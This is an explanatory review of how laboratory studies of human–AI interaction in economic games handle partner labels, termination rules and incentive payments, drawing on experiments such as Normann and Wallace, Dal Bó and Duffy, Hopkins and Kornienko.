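# Designing laboratory studies of human–AI interaction: hiding partner identity, unknown game lengths and payment tied to performance

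## What these experiments measure and the three choices they face

In laboratory studies of human–AI interaction, people make decisions with a machine, against it or on its advice, and earn money that depends on what they decide. The methods come mostly from experimental economics, where researchers have used computer programs as players for more than five decades. For most of that time, researchers used the programs to study people, keeping one side's play constant while they observed the other side. More recent studies use the same methods to examine how people treat machines, for example whether they cooperate with an algorithm as readily as with a person.

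Designers of such a study must choose what to tell participants about their partner and about when the game ends, and how to turn participants' decisions into pay. Each choice changes what participants have reason to do, and therefore what the experimenter can conclude from their behaviour.

### Why participants earn money

A prediction about how people will play a game depends on what they want from it. Experimenters cannot observe that directly, so they use payments to give participants a known goal. The economist Vernon Smith's theory of induced value sets out the conditions under which this works. Riedl (2011), in *Experimental Economics*, explains it with a market in red and blue paper strips. The strips are worthless in themselves, but the experimenter pays participants according to how many of each colour they hold at the end.

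Induced value requires that participants always prefer more money to less (monotonicity), that their earnings depend on their decisions and are not just a flat fee (salience), and that money outweighs anything else their decisions might affect, such as boredom or envy (dominance). In symbols, suppose that one more red strip pays x and one more blue strip pays y, and that a participant values each extra unit of money at a. Let c and d stand for whatever else an extra red or blue strip does for the participant's satisfaction, apart from the money. The participant's trade-off between red and blue strips is then

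(ax + c) ÷ (ay + d).

Salience means that x and y are not zero. Dominance makes c and d negligible. Monotonicity means that a is greater than zero, so a cancels. This leaves x ÷ y, the trade-off that the experimenter wrote into the payment table.

Most games with machine partners use points instead of paper strips. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), for example, people played against a chatbot or another person and earned £0.08 per point, plus a £5 fee for taking part. They took home £14.89 on average.

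Dominance is the condition most likely to fail, because many people care about what others earn. Riedl regards this as useful. In the dictator game, one participant divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Average gifts range from 10 to 52 percent of the total across experiments. Since giving costs the dictator real money, the size of the gift indicates how much the dictator cares about the other person's earnings. Experimenters can measure concern for a machine partner in the same way, although it is less obvious who benefits from the gift.

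### Two games about cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos used the following payoffs, in points, from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | Both earn 30 (the reward, R) | Participant earns 0 (the sucker's payoff, S), partner 37 |
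| Participant defects | Participant earns 37 (the temptation, T), partner 0 | Both earn 17 (the punishment, P) |

Defecting earns the participant 7 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 17 points more if the partner defects. A player who cares only about points should therefore defect whatever the partner does. But two players who both reason this way earn 17 points each, when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating. In a game that counts towards pay, each point is worth eight pence, so defecting on a cooperating partner earns an extra 56 pence.

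The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, gave each of four players 100 tokens per round to keep or put into a shared account. The software multiplied the account by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every player, including the contributor. Each player ends the round with 150 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 100 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything does best, ending with 212.5 tokens while the others get 112.5 each.

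In both games, a player cooperates by giving up some earnings so that others gain more than the player loses. Researchers use these games to study machines because this definition lets them compare the amount of cooperation with the amount people show each other, in the same units.

### Why the last round matters

Most experiments repeat the game. A round is one simultaneous decision by the players, and a supergame is the whole series of rounds with the same partner. Repetition gives people a selfish reason to cooperate as long as there is a later round, because their partner can then retaliate for a defection.

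Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Neither can retaliate after round ten, so a player who wants only points defects in that round. Both players can foresee this, and since cooperating in round nine won't change what happens in round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same argument applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts that neither player ever cooperates. It assumes that both players care only about their own points and that each expects the other to follow the same reasoning all the way through.

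People do not fully behave like this. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* used a 20-round game and notes that the prediction is the same as for a single round, but that people often cooperate in such dilemmas. Experimenters commonly see an end-game effect, in which cooperation falls as players approach a round they believe is the last. With experience, the fall can start earlier. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection in a typical game came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. Around 40 percent of the players kept cooperating even when it cost them a good deal. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017)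 describes the question of whether experience generally reduces cooperation as unsettled. It also found that the game's payoffs and length affect how much people cooperate at the start, contrary to backward induction.

If cooperation falls in the closing rounds of a human–AI experiment, the experimenter may be unable to tell whether participants are reacting to their partner or to the approaching end of the game. One remedy for this end-game effect is to fix the number of rounds without revealing it. Another is random termination, in which a draw after every round decides whether the game continues, and participants know the probability that it will. If that probability is high enough for the payoffs in use, even selfish players can have reason to cooperate. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* summarizes experiments that compare known with random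 endings, which have produced mixed results on how much difference the ending makes.

### The partner's behaviour and the partner's label

People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) observed weaker cooperation with an AI in nine experiments. Such a difference can have two causes. The machine may play differently from a person, by defecting more or forgiving less, and participants may respond to how it plays. Or participants may treat a partner worse because they believe it is a machine, even if it plays exactly as a person would.

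To separate these causes, researchers must distinguish the actual partner (who or what makes the decisions) from the stated partner (who or what the experimenter tells participants is making them). A study that compares people playing people with people playing an openly announced algorithm changes both at once. The result may be a sound measure of how people fare with that algorithm, but researchers cannot attribute the difference to either cause.

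Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, addressed this problem with an online experiment with 1,847 participants. Some played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against other people. Others played against an "imitator", an algorithm that copied the choices of earlier human players in comparable situations. Another group played against an "optimiser", trained to earn as much as possible against the imitator. All participants received a truthful description of their partner. The table shows the share who cooperated in the first round of a supergame, excluding each participant's first three supergames.

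| Continuation probability | Human partner | Imitator | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator played much as people did, so the gap of about 11 to 23 percentage points between the first two columns is mostly a response to what participants knew about the partner. The partner's behaviour also matters. The optimiser never opened with cooperation at the two lower probabilities, and participants cooperated with it far less than with the imitator. At 0.85 it always opened with cooperation, but people still cooperated with it less than with each other. They earned more against it, on average, than in any other condition.

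This separation is about as clean as truthful instructions allow, but it is not complete. Participants who faced the optimiser knew that it aimed to maximise its profit, so the partner's description changed along with its behaviour. The stakes were also small, since defecting on a cooperating partner earned only three pence more.

Researchers can also isolate the effect of behaviour by holding the label constant. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, told participants that they were playing with intelligent machines. These were language models given a selfish, a cooperative or a fair character. Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises, drew as much cooperation as human partners did. The cooperative agents drew less, although they consistently kept their promises. All three carried the same label, so the label alone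 cannot explain how people treated them. The agents also exchanged messages with participants before each decision, so the difference may lie partly in what they wrote.

Mutzner and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the behaviour constant while changing the label. Every group in their public goods game contained three people and one simple program, which some participants believed to be a fourth person and others knew as an AI. Contributions hardly differed between the two labels, and a true difference of more than about four tokens out of 100 is unlikely given the data. However, participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the program had contributed. A label may matter more when participants have a single partner to blame or exploit.

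### The norm against deception

Mutzner and colleagues' design requires a false statement, because half of the participants had to believe that a program was a person. Psychologists often accept this, but experimental economists mostly do not. Riedl defines deception as actively misleading participants, and reports that the norm against it is so strong that a study seen as breaking it is almost impossible to publish in an economics journal. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) still lists avoiding deception among the field's basic principles, along with induced value.

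Riedl gives two reasons for the norm. First, to draw conclusions from people's choices, an experimenter needs them to believe the rules, including those about money. Someone who suspects that the partner or the payment is invented may be playing a different game from the one in the instructions. Second, participants who learn that researchers lie may then distrust other researchers' honest experiments. How large these effects are in practice is an empirical question. In the study by Mutzner and colleagues, 18.6 percent of participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the main result.

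Omission is harder to classify. In one experiment, participants were told that they would play against a "decision maker", but not what kind. The description was true, but many may well have pictured a person.

### What economists had learned from computer players

The norm has shaped the evidence on machine partners. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) covers 90 experiments with computer players, in auctions, markets, bargaining and other settings as well as the two games above. (A journal version appeared in 2021 as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*.) March left out studies that used deception, so the review offers little evidence on what people do when they mistake a program for a person. Most of the experiments explained the computer's strategy in detail, and about half programmed the computer to play the strategy that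 game theory prescribes.

March found that people generally act more selfishly, and closer to the predictions of game theory, when they play against computers. They often learn to exploit the program, even when it adapts to them and they know little about it at first, although sophisticated algorithms sometimes outperform them. In public goods games, people contribute around 50 percent less when the other players are computers. Researchers usually attribute this difference to concern for other people, and the remaining contributions to participants who misunderstand the game.

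These results are limited evidence about AI. Only 54 of the 90 studies compared play with and without computers, and few were about the difference between people and machines. The programs also used fixed rules or fairly simple learning algorithms, which made them far simpler than a partner that can hold a conversation.

### How the three choices affect one another

The interpretation of the public goods results assumes that nobody receives what the computer earns, but participants will not always see it that way. If the experimenter hides the fact that a partner is a machine, its points seem to go to a person, and defecting seems to cost that person money. If the experimenter discloses the machine but says nothing about its earnings, participants usually conclude that no person gets them, as Blonski and colleagues point out about their own instructions. Labeling a partner a machine may therefore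 reduce cooperation partly because participants no longer think a person benefits. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines differ drastically in how they handle the machine's earnings and what they tell participants about them.

The effect of a known final round also depends on what participants know about their partner. Suppose they play ten rounds with the payoffs above against a program they know plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies their previous move. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 30 + 37 = 307 points, while defecting throughout earns 37 + 9 × 17 = 190. Backward induction no longer leads to defection in every round, because the program never defects first. A selfish participant should cooperate until round ten,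 so high cooperation need not indicate goodwill towards the machine. Longer games also make the partner's identity harder to conceal, because each additional round gives participants more behaviour from which to guess what they are playing.

The payment rule and the unknown ending both affect how much future rounds are worth to a participant. Anwar and Georgalos told participants that each supergame had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round, for an average of five rounds. They paid for every round of one supergame, chosen at random from seven, so a participant who gave up 7 points by cooperating now could hope to earn them back later. If they had paid only for the first round of each supergame, later rounds would have earned nothing, and a selfish participant would have had no financial reason to cooperate, whatever the chance of continuing.

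## Known, unknown and random endings: Normann and Wallace's comparison

An experimenter can announce the number of rounds, keep it secret (an unknown ending), or use random termination. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, compared all three in what they believed was the first single experiment to do so. All the players were people, so the results concern the effect of the ending, not of whether the partner is a human or an AI.

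Eighty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. Two cooperators earned 800 points each per round, and two defectors earned 350 each. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 1,000 and left the cooperator with 50. Each pair played one supergame in one of four treatments (versions of the experiment), with ten pairs in each. The treatments differed in what the instructions disclosed about the ending:

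- Known end: the game lasts 22 rounds.
- Unknown end: the game lasts at least 22 rounds. (It actually lasted 28.)
- Random end, low probability: the game lasts at least 22 rounds, and then continues with probability 1/6.
- Random end, high probability: the same, but with probability 5/6.

Everyone therefore played at least 22 rounds, and Normann and Wallace compared cooperation over the first 22. Three of the four sessions with a random end stopped after round 22, and the fourth, in the high-probability treatment, stopped after round 26.

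### When random termination makes cooperation worthwhile

With random termination, no round is certain to be the last, so players cannot use backward induction from a known final round, and a defector always risks losing some future earnings. The payoffs and the continuation probability, δ, determine whether that risk outweighs the immediate gain.

This example uses the payoffs from the previous section (R = 30, T = 37, P = 17 and S = 0) and a partner who plays the grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the supergame. This is the harshest punishment available, so if it cannot deter a selfish player from defecting, no other punishment can.

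The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on. A player who always cooperates can therefore expect to earn

R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP ÷ (1 − δ).

Cooperating earns at least as much if R ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

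δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

For these payoffs, the threshold is 7 ÷ 20, or 0.35. A larger temptation payoff raises it, and a lower payoff for mutual defection lowers it.

The same sum, with 1 in place of R, gives the expected length of a supergame, 1 ÷ (1 − δ). At δ = 0.8, the probability that Anwar and Georgalos used, a supergame lasts five rounds on average, but one in five ends after a single round and about 1 percent last longer than 20 rounds (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). Against a grim-trigger partner, constant cooperation earns 150 points on average and defection earns 105.

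Even above the threshold, cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner is likely enough to reciprocate. Against a partner who always defects, a player who opens with cooperation earns 17 points less than one who defects from the start. At δ = 0.8, opening with cooperation gains 45 points if the partner plays grim trigger. If the partner must be one of these two types, a selfish player should cooperate when the chance of grim trigger is at least 17 ÷ (17 + 45), or 27 percent. A player who considers the two types equally likely should cooperate if δ is at least 0.65.

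These beliefs matter in practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers. In the first round of the seventh supergame, 14 percent cooperated in treatments where δ was below the basic threshold and 49 percent where it was above. The rate was 56 percent where δ also passed the stricter test, which assumes even odds that the partner will cooperate, though cooperation was still low in some of these treatments. In a study with a machine partner, the label could change the odds that participants assume. A participant convinced that a machine will never reciprocate has no selfish reason to cooperate with it at any δ.

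### What Normann and Wallace found

For Normann and Wallace's payoffs, the threshold is 200 ÷ 650, or 0.31. Their low probability of 1/6 is below it and their high probability of 5/6 is well above it. In theory, then, selfish players can sustain cooperation in the high-probability treatment but not in the low-probability one. The 22 guaranteed rounds do not change the prediction for the low-probability treatment. Selfish players would defect once the draws began, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the last guaranteed round and, by backward induction, in every round before it.

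| Ending | Cooperation, rounds 1–22 | Cooperation, rounds 1–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Unknown | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Random, δ = 1/6 | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Random, δ = 5/6 | 61.3% | 62.4% |

None of the differences in average cooperation between treatments was statistically significant. The two random endings produced almost identical results, contrary to the theory.

The significant difference was in the closing rounds. With a known end, cooperation in each of rounds 20, 21 and 22 was lower than its average up to that point. No other treatment had a comparable drop. With an unknown end, cooperation rose after round 15. Cooperation declined towards round 22 in both random-end treatments, but not significantly.

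The averages did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that the ending doesn't matter. Cooperation varied enormously between pairs. In the known-end treatment, three pairs cooperated in at least 42 of their 44 decisions, and another three did so in 3 or fewer. With only ten pairs per treatment, the comparison could easily miss a large effect. By a rough calculation from the pair totals, cooperation could be anywhere from 16 percentage points higher with the known end to 55 points higher with the high-probability random end.

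Participants also had no chance to learn from an earlier supergame, which is why Dal Bó and Fréchette consider the result "not very informative". They estimated that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895, with payoffs held constant, would increase first-round cooperation by only about 14 percentage points in participants' first supergame, but by 39 points in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Normann and Wallace similarly suggested in the journal version of their paper, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment* (2012), that people may need to repeat the supergame before backward induction has much effect. They also found that cooperation increased with the expected length of the game.

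In 2004, Normann and Wallace concluded that experimenters should choose an ending mainly on practical grounds. They thought practicality and transparency favoured a known end, since researchers can test for an end-game effect and discard the affected rounds. Discarding rounds is less straightforward when the study compares human and machine partners. If participants start defecting in round 20 against a person but in round 17 against a machine, discarding the last three rounds removes the end-game effect from the human condition but leaves part of it in the machine condition.

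Machine partners may also behave differently from people when they know which round is last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) examined 25 language models in ten-round games. Some still cooperated more often than not in the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. In comparable experiments with people, the rate of cooperation in the last round is typically 10 to 20 percent. If a person plays one of these cooperative models, any last-round collapse in cooperation is likely to come from the person alone.

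### Why an unknown ending gives no prediction

The threshold for δ applies only if participants know the continuation probability, and with an unknown ending they have to guess it. Suppose two people reach round 23 of Normann and Wallace's unknown-end treatment. One thinks there is a 20 percent chance of another round after each round, and the other thinks it is 50 percent. With a threshold of 31 percent, the first has no selfish reason to cooperate and the second may have one, although both read the same instructions. Each also has to guess what the other believes. The experimenter observes none of these guesses, so neither high nor low cooperation can contradict the theory.

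Researchers can easily overlook whether players know how long a game will last. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated language models' cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas as a departure from backward induction. This assumed that the models knew the maximum number of rounds, but nobody had told them. The corrected version drops the comparison and reports the cooperation, which stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15, as observed behaviour.

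An experimenter doesn't need a theoretical prediction just to test whether people cooperate more with one partner than another. But if the ending is unknown, participants might expect a game with a program to last longer than a game with a person, who could get tired or leave. The experimenter could then mistake the effect of this expectation for an attitude towards machines.

### How an upper limit brings back backward induction

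Random termination also has a theoretical weakness. Participants know that a session cannot go on forever. If they all know that it must finish within two hours, for example, no supergame can go past a certain round, and backward induction can start from there. Normann and Wallace credit this objection to the economist Reinhard Selten and two co-authors. In theory, the objection holds however unlikely a supergame is to reach the limit. If the limit is 50 rounds and δ is 0.8, only about one supergame in 56,000 would reach it.

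Most participants are unlikely to reason back through 49 steps from an event this improbable. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, accepts that participants may privately expect the experimenter to stop the game early. But as long as this suspicion does not depend much on δ, a higher δ still makes them expect more future rounds. The suspicion may shift the exact threshold slightly, but comparisons between a low and a high δ remain valid.

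Time limits sometimes affect real sessions. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024), a die roll gave each group a 5/6 chance of continuing after every round. Three groups were still playing after round 10 or 11 when time ran short, so the experimenters announced that from then on the game would continue only if the die showed a one. They could have anticipated the problem, because with a 5/6 chance of continuing, about 13 percent of games go past round 11, which amounts to about two of the fifteen groups in the treatment.

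Some experimenters announce the maximum number of rounds, which is enough for backward induction even if nobody knows the actual length. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments*, told 384 participants that their game would last between 7 and 17 rounds and let them choose whether to find out the exact number. Pairs in which neither player knew the length avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end. But their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, and they earned no more on average than pairs who knew. Bruttel and colleagues had anticipated this faster decline because any round could be the last once the minimum has passed, and a player may defect for fear that the partner will do so first. The uninformed players had generally chosen not to know, so they may also have differed from the others in other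 ways.

Backward induction requires the number of rounds to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) removed this condition by giving one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower. A player who sees 20 knows that the game lasts either 20 or 25 rounds. If it lasts 25, the partner has seen 25 and so thinks it could last 30. Both players know that the game will end, but they have no commonly known last round from which to reason backwards.

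### What changes when people play many games

Dal Bó's experiment is the clearest counterpart to Normann and Wallace's. In it, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a series of short supergames and met each partner only once. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with a continuation probability δ of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other sessions, games had a known length of one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the random games. Any difference in first-round cooperation between a random game and its fixed counterpart therefore cannot come from the expected number of rounds. In a separate test, 93 percent of participants estimated the length of a random game correctly or too low, so overestimating the length does not explain their cooperation.

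The table shows the percentage who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three supergames of each treatment.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Known, four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Random, δ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Known, two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | – | – |

From the first round on, people cooperated more when the ending was random than when it was known, and the gap widened as the known end approached. In the last round of the four-round games, people cooperated about as rarely as in games with only one round.

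Dal Bó also tested the threshold itself, using two sets of payoffs for which the formula gives thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. At a δ of 0.5, which falls between them, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second. The gap was large only at this δ, where the threshold predicts a difference. The second set's smaller temptation to defect could make cooperation more attractive at any δ, but that set produced no more mutual cooperation in one-round games and only slightly more at δ = 0.75 (26 against 21 percent).

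Experience probably explains part of the contrast with Normann and Wallace's results, and game length may explain another part. In a four-round game the end is always close, whereas most of their 22 rounds were far from the end under every rule.

Random endings can also produce less cooperation than known ones. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, had 240 people play prisoner's dilemmas in which they could switch between cooperation and defection about six times a second. Supergames lasted 20 or 60 seconds, exactly when the end was known and on average when it was random. In the longer games, participants cooperated about two-thirds of the time under either rule. In the shorter ones, they cooperated 63 percent of the time with a known end but only 52 percent with a random one.

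Fast reactions weaken the usual argument against known endings. Mutual cooperation earned each player one point per second, and defecting on a cooperator earned two. If the partner takes a second to retaliate, a defector gains one point and then loses one for every second that remains. Defection therefore raises a player's score only in about the last two seconds. Participants defected just before the end, but they did so later as they gained experience. In games with separate rounds, such as those in the study by Mao and colleagues, players usually learn to defect earlier.

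This explains why a known end did little to reduce cooperation, but not why a random end reduced it more. Bigoni and colleagues attribute that to learning. When the length of a game is unpredictable, people learn less from its outcome about which strategy works, so they take longer to abandon constant defection. To test this, they ran another treatment with the same varied lengths as the short random games, but announced each length beforehand. Both the variation and the unpredictability slowed the move towards cooperation, and unpredictability had the larger effect. These results are more relevant to studies of algorithms that respond almost instantly, as in automated trading, than to studies of a chatbot that makes one decision per round.

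The evidence from public goods games is mixed. Anderson and colleagues gave 180 students five tokens per round, each worth $1 to its owner or $0.50 to each of the four group members if invested. They compared the treatment with a 5/6 chance of continuing to games with known ends after 6 and 11 rounds. The threshold formula gives 0.33 here, which is below 5/6, so theory allows for full cooperation in the random treatment. People invested about half of their tokens at first under all three rules. As a known end approached, investment fell, to about half a token per person late in the 11-round games. It stayed near 2.5 tokens in the few random games that lasted that long. On average, only about four in fifteen random games continue past round 7.

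Overall, investment was significantly higher with a random ending, even though each group played only one supergame. Anderson and colleagues describe two earlier public goods experiments, by Tan and Wei and by Lugovskyy and co-authors, in which total contributions did not differ significantly between random and known endings. Both found some sign of higher contributions in the late rounds of games with random endings. A known ending seems to reduce late cooperation fairly consistently, while its effect on average cooperation depends on the game and on how many rounds fall close to the end.

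### When the draw produces unusual lengths

Random termination adds noise that a known end avoids, because the lengths that happen to come up affect later play. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, found that people were more likely to cooperate in the first round of a supergame after a long supergame than after a short one. Each additional round in the previous game raised the chance by about six percentage points at first, although this estimate was only marginally significant. Two earlier experiments they cite had similar results. A selfish player who fully trusts the announced probability has no reason to react this way, because the length of one game gives no information about the next.

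Differences in game length could bias a comparison between human and AI partners. If the first game lasts nine rounds in the sessions with human partners and one round in the sessions with an AI, participants with human partners may cooperate more in later games for that reason alone. Length also affects behaviour because some people defect in the round they guess will be the last.

One solution is to draw the lengths in advance and use them in every treatment. Anwar and Georgalos used the same seven lengths in all sessions, so differences in length cannot explain differences between partners. They accepted only sequences with a median length of five rounds, but an 80 percent chance of continuing gives a median of four (and an average of five), so their procedure favoured slightly longer games than the announced probability implies. With a single sequence, the results may also depend on its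 particular order of short and long games. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reduced this risk by running two or three sessions of each main treatment, varying the lengths between sessions but using the same sets of lengths across treatments.

Games can still be too short to be useful when their lengths are drawn in advance. At δ = 0.75, only 42 percent of supergames reach a fourth round, so participants may not have enough rounds to work out how an unfamiliar machine behaves. Raising δ makes games longer but also changes the incentive to cooperate. Experimenters can instead guarantee a number of rounds before the draws begin, as Normann and Wallace did. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) is an extreme case, with language models playing 200 guaranteed rounds followed by random termination at δ = 0.75. The draws add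 three rounds on average, so nearly all observed play takes place before the game can end.

The incentive to cooperate weakens over the guaranteed rounds, because a player has fewer of them left to lose by defecting, until only the uncertain rounds remain. Experimenters can correct for this by reducing the payoffs. If each guaranteed round pays 75 percent as much as the one before, the next round is worth the same, on average, as one with full payoffs and a 75 percent chance of taking place.

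Fréchette and Yuksel compared this correction with ordinary random termination and two other methods. Their 192 participants first played 12 supergames with payoffs that put the threshold at 0.29, then 6 with payoffs that raised it to 0.86. Since δ was always 0.75, mutual cooperation was possible in theory only in the first 12.

| Method | Average rounds played | First-round cooperation, threshold 0.29 | First-round cooperation, threshold 0.86 |
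|---|---|---|---|
| Random termination after every round | 4.5 | 75% | 20% |
| Four guaranteed rounds with shrinking payoffs, then random termination | 7.5 | 53% | 25% |
| Random termination in blocks of four rounds | 6.1 | 61% | 18% |
| Four guaranteed rounds with shrinking payoffs, then one final choice | 5 | 68% | 18% |

In the block method, which Fréchette and Yuksel introduced, participants play four rounds before learning whether and when the game ended. If it ended in round two, for example, their decisions in rounds three and four do not count. If it has not ended, they start another block. The experimenter observes at least four decisions per person in every game, while the chance that each round counts is the same as under ordinary random termination. Cooperation tended to recover at the start of a new block, but this effect had disappeared by the twelfth supergame.

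The method with one final choice replaces the random phase with a single decision between grim trigger and constant defection, and participants are paid what those strategies would have earned on average. This fixes the length of the game but did not preserve the incentives of a repeated game. As participants gained experience, their final choice no longer depended on the partner's earlier choices, and cooperation fell over the first four rounds much as it does with a known end. In the late supergames of the three methods with random termination, people were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round five if both players had cooperated in round one than if the partner alone had defected. With the final choice, the difference was only 3 points. Fréchette and Yuksel advise against using this method to study infinitely repeated games unless the players can communicate.

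Fréchette and Yuksel recommend ordinary random termination as the default, because behaviour under it responded most strongly to the change in payoffs and it leaves time for more supergames. Shrinking payoffs make behaviour less sensitive to earlier games, which helps when samples are small, but they also changed the strategies people used. An estimated 26 percent of participants always defected with shrinking payoffs, compared with 14 percent under ordinary random termination, and the share using grim trigger was 10 percent rather than 32 percent. Strategies under the block method were closer to those under ordinary random termination. Fréchette and Yuksel suggest blocks for experimenters who need longer games, provided that participants play enough games for the recovery between blocks to fade.

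## Playing against a robot whose strategy is disclosed: Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko

With random termination, participants know how likely another round is, but they still have to guess what their partner will do in it. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this uncertainty too. Their participants knew they were playing a computer that used grim trigger, meaning that once a participant defected, it would never cooperate again in that supergame. The instructions explained this rule, and participants had to answer quiz questions about it correctly before they could start. In every round, the decision screen also showed the move the computer was about to make.

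### Why the game becomes an individual decision

The table shows the participant's points in each round.

| | Computer cooperates | Computer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 75 | 15 |
| Participant defects | 120 | 30 |

The computer's moves depend only on the participant's own earlier choices, so the participant doesn't have to guess what another person will do. With these payoffs, the threshold formula from the previous section, (T − R) ÷ (T − P), gives (120 − 75) ÷ (120 − 30), or 0.5. Cooperating therefore earns more on average if the continuation probability, δ, is above 0.5, and defecting earns more if it is below.

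When δ is above the threshold, a player earns the most points on average by cooperating with this computer. Between two people, a δ that high only makes cooperation possible, and whether it is the better choice depends on what each player expects the other to do.

The same policy is best in every round. Defecting on the computer gains 45 points immediately but loses 45 points in each later round. At δ = 0.7, a participant can expect another 2.33 rounds however many have already been played, so defecting loses a net 60 points on average, whether in round one or round five. After a defection, the computer never cooperates again, so returning to cooperation earns 15 points instead of 30 and brings no later benefit. A participant who follows the best policy therefore never switches between cooperation and defection within a supergame.

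Errors would be harder to identify if the computer played tit-for-tat. A participant could then defect once, gaining 45 points, and cooperate again in the next round, losing 60. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024) note in an earlier version of the paper that cooperation would be the best policy only when δ is at least 0.75. Returning to cooperation after a defection could also be quite sensible.

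### Participants, games and pay

In late 2020, 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, took part online while an experimenter supervised them over Zoom. A second sample was 149 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ: 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. The best policy was to cooperate in the eight supergames with the two highest values and defect in the other sixteen. Duffy and colleagues chose these values so that always cooperating and always defecting would earn the same on average, and so that someone who cooperated half the time would not match the best policy by accident.

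Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko ran in-person sessions with 101 other students in 2025, after referees questioned how robust the results were. These sessions used higher values of δ (0.1, 0.4, 0.67, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85) and kept each value for four supergames in a row.

For each value of δ, the computer drew one of the four supergames for payment, and every point in it was worth one cent. Students in the first sample also received a fixed $7, and online workers received $1. Average earnings were $17.90 for the first student sample (including a small amount from an unrelated task), $10.37 for the online workers and $26.52 for the students in 2025.

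### How far people departed from the best policy

| | Students, 2020 | Online workers | Students, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 48 | 48 | 99 |
| First-round cooperation (best policy) | 48% (33%) | 52% (33%) | 62% (67%) |
| Cooperation in all rounds (best policy) | 50% (54%) | 56% (54%) | 57% (89%) |
| Decisions that matched the best policy | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| People who cooperated at least once after defecting | 52% | 54% | 60% |
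| People who followed the best policy throughout | 2 of 100 | 1 of 149 | 3 of 101 |

Total cooperation in the first two samples was close to the level under the best policy, but only because people cooperated too often when δ was low and stopped cooperating too early when it was high, and these errors cancelled out. In the 2025 sessions, about 86 percent of participants would have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game.

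Some figures differ between versions of the paper. The introduction to *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) gives the best overall cooperation rate as 56 percent, but 26 cooperative choices out of 48 is 54 percent. The 2026 introduction gives 40 percent as the share of the 2025 students who cooperated after defecting, but in the detailed results 40 percent is the share who never did.

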